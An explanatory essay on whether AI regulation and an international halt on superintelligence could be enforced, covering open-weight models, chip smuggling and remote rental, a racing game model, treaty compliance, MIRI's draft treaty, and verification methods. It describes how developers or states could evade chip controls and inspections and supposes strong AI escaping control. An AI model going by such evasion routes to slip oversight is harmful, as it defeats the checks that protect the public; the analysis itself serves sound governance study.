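The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president can't do this by executive order alone. A federal agency can sometimes override state law, but only with power Congress has given it, and Congress hasn't clearly given any agency that power over frontier AI.

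As of December 2026, the state laws still stand. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto their bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

### Models that anyone can copy

Even a government with power over every company on its territory can't easily control a model that a foreign company has given away. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

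A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours. Running the model is harder, because holding it in memory would take 13 Nvidia H100 chips. Most hobbyists therefore cannot run the largest models, but a criminal group that can rent the chips could.

Nobody can reliably recall copies of a model once its weights are public. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly about a week later. A government could order a company such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model, which would stop many casual users. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it, remove its safeguards, and share it from a country that didn't restrict it.

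A law can still work before a model's release if authorities can enforce it against the developer. The EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some of its paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk. However, the Commission could fine a foreign developer with no European business but might never collect the money.

Open-weight models therefore limit what a national law can achieve even when every domestic company obeys it. If American law kept a dangerous ability out of American products, a foreign open-weight model might offer it three months later, or six to seven months later if the ability were hacking, by Epoch AI's estimate. Defenders could use the delay to find and repair flaws in important software. The delay would be much less useful against a new biological weapon, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

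Restricting open-weight models also has drawbacks, because outside researchers can examine these models without the developer's permission and customers can keep running them whatever a foreign government does. The order that made Anthropic disable two models for every customer in June 2026 gave foreign businesses a good reason to want models they can keep running.

### Smuggled and rented chips

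A country that can't regulate a foreign developer may still be able to limit the developer's supplies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions ever since. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

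The range is very wide because smugglers who succeed don't report how many chips they moved. If all 140,000 chips were H100s in one place, they could do nearly five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days. With 10,000 chips, a single run would take about 290 days. But smuggled chips go to many different buyers, so few developers could assemble enough for a run of that size.

Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the central estimate for 2024 alone.

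Chinese developers could also legally avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. The export rules applied to shipping chips, so a company in Beijing that used chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet hadn't imported anything. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The rule relies on the data centre's need for American chips, so the US government doesn't need power over the Chinese customer.

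*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is a forecast, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. A data centre could also hide its Chinese customers behind a company registered in Singapore. Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in early December.

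A control on chips can cause a useful delay even if developers partly evade it. Suppose again that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A developer with a third of the leader's computing power would then reach that ability about a year later, and one with a ninth would reach it about two years later. Smuggling and renting shorten the delay, but they don't remove it unless they replace all the missing chips.

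On the same assumption, a three-month lag corresponds to having only about a quarter less computing power than the leader. Chinese developers probably have a much larger shortage. They may be making up the difference by training more efficiently, learning from published research and distilling American models, and chip controls don't prevent any of these. Such controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, so the controls may work less well the longer they last.

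How much this matters depends on the law's aim. Halving the number of chips that reach a rival is well worth doing if the aim is to give American developers time to improve their safeguards, or defenders time to repair software. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building strong AI, a smuggler who supplies enough chips for one successful training run could defeat it, even if customs officers stop every other smuggler.

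## Whether states would keep an international agreement

If one training run anywhere could produce strong AI, a country that bans it also needs its rivals to ban it. They could sign an agreement, but each government would have to keep its promise while suspecting that others were breaking theirs.

### The race as a game

The argument that states will race has a simple form in game theory. Two rival states each choose whether to hold back from building strong AI or race to build it, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome, with State A's first. Higher numbers are better.

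| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so both prefer mutual restraint. But if State B holds back, State A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If State B races, State A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. State A therefore does better by racing whatever State B does. The same is true for State B, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

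Verification changes the choice, because a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing too. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of discovering a secret project early enough for the other state to catch up, which leaves each with 1. A state that cheats an honest partner can then expect

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

If p is above one third, a state can expect less from cheating than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement, so even fairly unreliable inspectors can remove the incentive to cheat.

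A state also has to worry that its partner is already cheating. Let q be the probability that the partner is honest. A state that holds back can expect 3q + p(1 − q), and one that races can expect (4 − 3p)q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when

q > (1 − p) ÷ 2p

Good verification can support an agreement between states that hardly trust each other. If inspectors catch half of all secret projects, a state should keep the agreement only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be honest. If they catch 80%, a one-in-eight chance that the partner is honest is enough.

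Suppose strong AI might escape control whoever builds it, and this shared risk lowers both states' payoffs by d if either races. Even without inspectors, a state should then hold back if q is greater than 1 ÷ d. With d at 2, it needs to be more than 50% confident that its partner will hold back, and with d at 10, more than 10%. But a state that is sure its rival is racing still does better by joining in, since it faces the danger anyway and might at least win. Staying out would be better only if a second racer made an accident much more likely, perhaps because both would cut corners.

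Real governments can often punish a cheat year after year, which makes many agreements easier to keep than a game with a single choice suggests. That threat is weaker if the winner of the AI race becomes too powerful to punish. Inspections might also do some harm. If an agreement collapsed, what inspectors had revealed about each side could make the race that followed more reckless. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to build AI faster, and found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's abilities.

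### Whether danger would bring rivals together

McGinnis thought the military value of AI would defeat any treaty, which implies that the reward for racing alone is very large. Mark Gubrud raised a different problem in 1997. According to Kaj_Sotala and colleagues, he argued that molecular nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision) could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation between them considerably harder, and that strong AI could contribute to this. Sanctions would have little effect on a country that can make everything it needs.

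Shulman and Armstrong, by contrast, argued in 2009 that strong AI could be destabilising to an unprecedented degree, which might lead world leaders to cooperate more than usual.

No country can yet make the best AI chips entirely by itself, so Gubrud's argument doesn't describe the present. But if he is right, an agreement would probably be easier to enforce now than after strong AI had made countries less dependent on each other.

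Shulman and Armstrong's argument depends on leaders believing in the danger before it has hurt anyone. The nuclear precedent gives this assumption some support. After the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, fear led them to sign, within a year, a treaty banning most nuclear tests. However, their combined stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

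### How well states keep treaties

The dispute over strong AI is partly about whether states keep treaties in general. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that they mostly do. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, and once officials have built routines around a treaty, following it is easier than deciding each time whether to break it. In the authors' view, states that fall short usually do so because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to comply, or change takes time. They therefore recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help rather than sanctions, which they thought were expensive and mostly a waste of time.

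George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was mainly because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A landlocked country, for example, could comply with a whaling ban without changing its behavior. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so heavier punishment is needed to prevent it.

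Each side is probably right about a different kind of AI agreement. If states agreed to report AI accidents to each other, most failures would probably come from vague definitions and inexperienced officials, as they have in California. A promise to stop developing the most valuable technology in the world would demand about as much of states as a treaty can.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence on what treaties achieve. The researchers searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records over ten years, as Hoffman explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment and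 security mostly did not.

Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* recommends adding enforcement mechanisms to treaties, because enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make them more effective.

These results fit the argument of Downs and his colleagues better than that of Chayes and Chayes, because states can comply fully with a treaty that changes nothing. They don't prove that enforcement makes treaties work, since states may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep. Comparing a treaty's members with non-members is also of little use when almost every country has joined, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

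The success of trade treaties may be hard to repeat with strong AI. A country that loses sales to an illegal tariff can raise its own tariffs in return, which hurts the country that broke the treaty and helps some of the retaliating country's industries. If a rival breaks an agreement on strong AI, the matching response is to resume building it, which increases the danger for everyone.

### Two broken treaties

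The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

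The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010, with minor exceptions. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, so someone was almost certainly making the gas again. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese foam makers had meanwhile told investigators from an environmental group that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

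| | Biological weapons | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who cheated | The Soviet government | Companies, many of them in eastern China |
| What they gained | Secret weapons | Slightly cheaper foam |
| How outsiders found out | Mainly from defectors | By measuring the air |
| How long it took | More than a decade | About six years |
| What followed | Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, though the US government still doubts that Russia complied | China enforced the ban and emissions fell |

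CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can sample, so inspectors could detect it without China's permission. The Soviet biological weapons programme left hardly any such trace, and its laboratories looked much like those that make vaccines. China's government could also stop a few foam makers without giving up anything it valued, while the Soviet government would have had to shut down its own programme.

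CFC-11 cheating was also easy to reverse. Other chemicals for making foam were already on sale, and ozone damage builds up slowly, so six years of illegal production did limited harm. A secret strong AI project might do irreversible harm in much less time. A government would probably run such a project or willingly protect it.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The fullest attempt to design a treaty around these problems is the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China. It would work as follows:

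1. The coalition enforces that ban, and allows no more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.
2. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free.
3. Governments locate the AI chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory.
4. Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.
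5. Governments also ban research that would make frontier models more capable or help people evade the monitoring.
6. Members deny chips to countries that stay out, and may impose sanctions or, in the last resort, disrupt a project by other means.

People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue to improve. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of keeping AI systems aligned with human goals.

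The limit on cluster size makes the training ban practical to enforce. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone trying to get there much faster would need many more chips, and a larger cluster is easier to detect.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the game above, that makes d enormous, so almost any chance that a rival is honest justifies holding back. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough reason to hold back. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and openness.

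They also explain why one country can't achieve much alone. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

The draft has a weakness similar to one in the Biological Weapons Convention. Surprise inspections need the approval of an executive council that acts only by consensus and at first includes only the United States and China, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering, since neither can veto the other's use of satellites.

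### What inspectors would have to check

Training a model takes specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity, all of which inspectors can look for, although it releases nothing into the air that a distant station could measure.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory and sales records, customs data, inspections | Existing methods, but chips already sold or smuggled are hard to trace |
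| Where the data centres are | Satellite and heat images, electricity use | Works for large sites, less well for small or underground ones |
| Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Inspectors on site, monitoring devices, features built into chips | Inspectors could start now; tamper-proof devices are still research |
| How much computation a run used | The developer's records, with inspectors repeating samples | Research |
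| Whether anyone is working on banned methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Old methods that often fail |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how inspectors might check a training run without watching all of it. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run. They would then repeat a small part of that run to see whether they got the same result.

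Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips. If a developer secretly used 2,000 of its 100,000 chips for an illegal run, a random check of 150 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2,000. However, sampling can't detect the use of chips that inspectors don't know exist.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, concludes that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to very soon, given strong political will and some help from the countries under inspection. But it says engineers must start developing several things early, including chips that can only run models, data centres that both sides trust, and better protection against theft of model weights. It adds that good verification could encourage states to reach an agreement, as the game also predicts.

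*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Even if each layer had only a 30% chance of catching a secret project, all six together would catch it about 88% of the time, provided that one layer's failure didn't make another's more likely. But a government determined to cheat would probably try to defeat several layers at once, by building a secret site with smuggled chips and loyal staff.

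### Secrecy, cheaper training and military use

Inspectors who can examine a rival's chips may also learn its secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and model weights are small enough to steal on a portable drive. Nuclear scientists working on a similar problem have built prototype devices that measure a warhead and show an inspector whether it passes without revealing its design. An equivalent for AI would show only whether a cluster had stayed below its limit, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

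How easily chips can be hidden also affects how low a treaty can set its threshold. About 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. They would cost roughly $30 million and, with cooling, use about as much electricity as 1,200 American homes, so a government could easily hide them in an ordinary industrial building. The 29,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use more than 40 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. The strict limit in MIRI's draft leaves a wider margin of safety but makes cheating harder to detect.

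Enforcement gets harder every year as training needs less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one chip after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which the drafters think might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

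This is why they would ban research as well as large training runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview many of them. But a new training method can start as one person's idea, and interviews are a poor way to find it. In the United States, the research ban would also face the constitutional objections to restricting publication. Still, the drafters' own figures suggest that without a research ban, a treaty based only on chips would fail within a few years.

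A state could also leave the treaty openly. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later. A country with 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues admit that letting countries keep their chips makes such a quick breakout possible. They accept the risk so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on other states to respond in time.

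Armed forces have strong reasons to want AI and to keep inspectors away from it. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that in 2000 the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The same chips can be used to plan deliveries with an old model, guide a weapon or train a new model. A government could put a secret project in a military data centre if the treaty exempted such sites, but if the treaty covered them, generals would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

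American and Soviet generals did eventually accept such visits. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Those inspectors mainly had to check the size of what left the factory, whereas AI inspectors would need to know what the chips inside a facility were doing.

### Where diplomacy stands

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which goes further than California's reporting law. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree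 on common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A year is very little time, but governments have moved quickly before. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. Guterres is also asking for much less than MIRI's drafters are. His framework would manage the risks of frontier AI without necessarily stopping anyone from building it.

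Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries had signed a declaration in Paris on AI safety. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

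The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Much of it is a promise to agree on rules later. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. Downs and his colleagues would expect the signatories to keep these promises easily, because they require so little. The Call may still be useful if it produces shared tests that a stricter agreement could use.

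The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are almost identical apart from the White House's name for AI.

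AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an agreement that the two presidents reached in Shenzhen in November, as described by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In the same sentence, he said that it covered "any military decisions" and that it limited autonomy in "major military actions". These are very different promises, and Chayes and Chayes describe how this kind of ambiguity leads to disputes. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, since a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

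The two presidents disagreed publicly on regulation more generally, with Trump rejecting global AI rules and Xi calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities) could threaten human survival.

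China's statements may be sincere, but they also suit its interests, because a country that is behind loses less from a halt than the leader does. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the administration tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Each government's position is roughly what one would expect from the race argument, although both now say that AI poses risks worth discussing.

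The incident channel resembles the early steps in MIRI's staged plan, which begins with openness and builds towards inspections. If both governments report accidents honestly, the channel could also help each judge how dangerous strong AI is. Neither has yet agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.
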